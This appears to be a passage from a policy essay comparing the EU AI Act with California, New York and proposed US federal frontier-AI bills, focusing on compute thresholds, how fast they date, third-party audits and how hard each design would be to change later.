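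The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details of these essential requirements. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself and then adds the CE marking. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change and described it in the original assessment. This exception resembles the change control plans for American medical devices and has the same weakness.

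The classification depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions and advertising. This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its purpose is clear.

### Models without a purpose

When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Under that draft, a company selling such a model could have argued that the model had no particular purpose and so was not high-risk. A small firm that turned the model into a hiring tool would then have borne all the duties, though it could not inspect how the developer had trained the model.

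Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk would also have worked poorly, because the duties for high-risk systems assume that the provider can say who will use the system and for what. France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave these models to codes of conduct. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to cover them in a separate chapter.

Under this chapter, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

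The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models take very little from product safety law. These models carry no CE marking, and until harmonised standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Legislators in effect decided that the product analogy did not fit general-purpose models, but they kept it for everything else.

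They also allowed exceptions to the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how independently the model acts and how many businesses use it.

The new chapter kept the product template's rule that duties generally begin when a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. This may cause trouble later, because such duties, like approval before release, come too late for a model that does harm during testing.

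### Postponements

Most of the act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU legislators agreed on new dates in 2026.

| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
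| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The rules on hiring and credit scoring will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added last, took effect within a year of the act's entry into force. The comparison is a little unfair because that chapter imposes fewer duties. But a borrowed template can be slow to start because it depends on supporting institutions. Here, those were committees of engineers who had decades of experience with machinery but very little with bias in hiring software.

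The delay is also a reason to be careful about calling the high-risk rules outdated, because nobody has yet seen how they work in practice. They may suit a hiring program of 2028 well, since it will still have a specific purpose. They look less suitable for an agent that runs a company's whole personnel department and decides for itself when to rank people.

The threshold is easier to change. The Commission can alter it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. It also lets the Commission supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators.

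### An American number that outlived its law

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The order's threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

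The compute threshold in Biden's executive order has outlasted the order itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the order. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same number. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses both the number and the phrase about integers. If we measure only how long laws last, the order looks short-lived, even though its central definition is now in two state laws.

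Both state laws mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report that includes an assessment of those risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York revised its law to resemble California's but kept a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and put the new oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services.

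From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can update it, so California's compute threshold is harder to change than the European one, even though officials will review it more regularly.

### How fast a compute threshold dates

A developer can estimate the computation that training takes with a simple formula:

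computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

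6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is well above the European threshold and well below the American one. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of about six each year.

| When a developer trains the model | Operations for the same ability | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
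|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| A year later | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Two years later | 1 × 10^24 | No | No |

At this rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. A new model could then be as capable as one that California regulates today and still fall below the lower European threshold.

The sixfold figure is a very uncertain average, and the computation needed for the abilities that worry regulators most could fall at a different rate. The formula also leaves out other ways to make a model more capable, such as using extra computation while it answers or training a small model on a large one's output. The introduction to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate training data, while SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention generated data.

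In 2026, developers did not reliably use efficiency gains for larger training runs, so even some of the newest models fell below the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan (December 2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counted the computation as California law does, these models are not "frontier models" under that law. A single larger model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duty to report before release applies only to models above the threshold.

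Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude have typically been too high. Outsiders who thought a model was covered could easily have been wrong, and a regulator would have to rely on the company's own records to find out whether it was.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, and the largest training runs keep growing, the threshold should rise, or it will eventually cover dozens of ordinary models. If they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall, because each year a smaller training run is enough to reach that level.

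The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require an official in the Commerce Department to set the compute threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk, and to take advances in efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only gives the official power to "increase" it. The drafters may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that the law would not expand to cover them. The bill also requires a review at least every two years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 36-fold between reviews two years apart. Any change to the threshold would then take at least another 180 days to come into force.

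The same bill also classifies companies by revenue and spending. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers, which must have outside verification, are those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Better algorithms don't directly weaken these thresholds, and accountants already check figures of this kind. But a company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion without yet selling anything would not count as large.

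### What the American bills borrow

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a broad bill that also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards. Its rules for frontier models drew heavily on California law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as California's SB 53.

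The draft would also have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have made rules about how people use AI. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from pre-empting it. Congress would in effect have copied California's duties while stopping California from improving them. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake".

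A reasonable counterargument is that a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting national policy. In a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the next version for offering uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

That version was the July FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Hashim and colleagues point out that by November none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

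| Proposal | Main template | Who tests or audits | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | California's disclosure law, with audits | Licensed private bodies | Displaced for three years if they concern development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Company audits | Licensed private bodies | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Company audits | Independent private bodies | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Drug approval | Independent private bodies | Stay in force |
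| SAFE AI Act | Bank supervision and liability law | The government | Stay in force |

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could easily return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between three senators, including the majority leader, on a bill that would override state laws. The bill would also give developers a duty of care, a concept from negligence law, and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The senators had not published a text at that point.

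#### The FRONTIER Act and acceptable risk

The July FRONTIER Act combined company audits with drug law's practice of weighing benefits against risks. Auditors, called independent verification organizations, would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Because a model has no fixed use, an auditor would have had to weigh its benefits against a small chance of a disaster that had never happened.

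Other parts of the bill were better prepared for change. An organization applying for a licence would have to explain how its tests would keep pace with the technology, and would lose the licence if technical progress made its methods obsolete. Few older regimes have a provision as direct. But the new office would have to notice that the methods were obsolete, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the office's many other jobs: writing rules, licensing the auditors, reading incident reports, reviewing the thresholds and advising on emergency orders.

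The November revision keeps the independent auditors but sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked senators for standards that the government sets and enforces, with mandatory independent audits. Without a binding standard, an auditor can report that a company follows its own framework, but that is little evidence that the framework is any good.

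#### The MONITOR Act and informal approval

The Trump administration's current practice is a closer precedent for the MONITOR Act than drug law is. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize that practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got permission for a broad launch in July 2026. By then, OpenAI had seen the government use export controls against Anthropic.

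LawAI shares the Cato Institute's concern about a veto without rules, and adds that nobody designed these powers for frontier AI. A statute could fix that, but it would also make permanent a type of control that officials improvised in a few months from existing powers. Approval suits a government that has export controls and can stop a release. Officials chose it under pressure, without comparing it with rules on how companies build and use models internally.

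#### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the least like product safety law. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so the bill would cover internal use, which the European act largely leaves out. The Commerce Department could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

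The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would administer the bill's limits on capability growth. It could also limit development resources and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

Bank regulation has a precedent for a limit on growth. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it managed its risks better. The limit lasted until June 2025. It was easy to apply because regulators can add up a bank's assets in dollars.

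AI capabilities have no such unit. A regulator could use test scores, but a benchmark stops showing growth once models answer nearly everything correctly, and a developer could focus on abilities the tests don't measure. Limiting inputs such as computation would be easier to enforce. But Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, more than anything else, have driven recent gains in capability, so a limit on computation might slow progress less than legislators expected. He also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests the limit would still have some effect.

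Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" and says it will adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leaving the safety standards to an agency should help it do so.

The bill's 18-month delay works against this. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, it would fall about fifteenfold in that time, so any compute threshold in the bill could be badly out of date when it took effect. Only the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. For a year and a half, the government could stop a dangerous model, but companies would have no standards in force for judging in advance what counted as dangerous. That would be close to the present informal system, though with a firmer legal basis.

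### Auditors on the model of finance

While Congress debates these bills, the White House and the companies have signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The task force is due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027.

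"Internal controls" is a term from accounting, and most of the arrangement has a counterpart in company law. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish accounts checked by independent accountants since the 1930s. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on these accountants to do it. The public is in a similar position with AI developers, which run most of the tests on their own models.

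Financial auditing depends on detailed accounting standards, courts that can punish executives who mislead auditors, and, in the United States since 2002, a separate board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that Arthur Andersen, its auditor, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. The United States had by then relied on company audits for nearly seventy years without such inspections.

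The White House has so far adopted auditing without most of these supports. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and because the commitments are voluntary, a company can ignore a bad report without breaking the law. The July FRONTIER Act went further and would have barred a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The bill would also have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, took this requirement as a sign that legislators remembered the lessons of finance.

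Even a strict version would leave AI models harder to audit than accounts. An accountant can count the stock in a warehouse and compare it with the books. An AI auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed method for checking whether those tests would reveal a dangerous ability. Auditors may therefore concentrate on paperwork, which they can judge, and a clean audit could make a company look safer than anyone knows it to be.

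The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against what critics called the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Companies that have already hired auditors for the White House will probably find similar requirements in a statute easier to accept. They may also press Congress to recognize their existing audits. A voluntary arrangement made in a few months could then become the basis of a law.

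### Which parts would be hard to change

Numbers and deadlines have changed easily so far. Between June and July, the sponsors of the federal bill cut the time limit for reporting incidents from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York. EU legislators took less than a year to move the dates for high-risk systems.

The 10^26 threshold may be harder to change than the other numbers. A state that lowered it alone would cover models that its neighbours did not, and companies would object to keeping two lists of covered models. As more laws adopt the threshold, each legislature has more reason to keep it, even though it began as a stopgap. Legislators could avoid this by giving one agency the power to set and lower the threshold for all of them.

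The EU's classification of AI by purpose is harder to change. The Commission can add high-risk uses to the list and alter the compute threshold, but turning a law about products on the market into one about what happens inside a laboratory would take new legislation. By 2028 thousands of firms will have written technical files, trained staff and bought software to comply with the high-risk rules, and the standards bodies will have spent at least five years on the details, so all of them would have something to lose if the EU started again.

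A weak federal law could also make a stronger one less likely. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues this about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that passing it would end today's very good chance of getting a stronger law. That is plausible, because legislators who have just passed an AI law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The steamboat laws are evidence for his view, since Congress took 14 years to tighten the first one. But the next serious incident could lead Congress to act much sooner, and legislators could then build on the duties that companies already had.

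The choice of regulator would probably be the hardest decision to reverse in the United States. All three main bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already has AI testing staff but also exists to promote American business. Congress took twenty years to end the Atomic Energy Commission's similar double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power.
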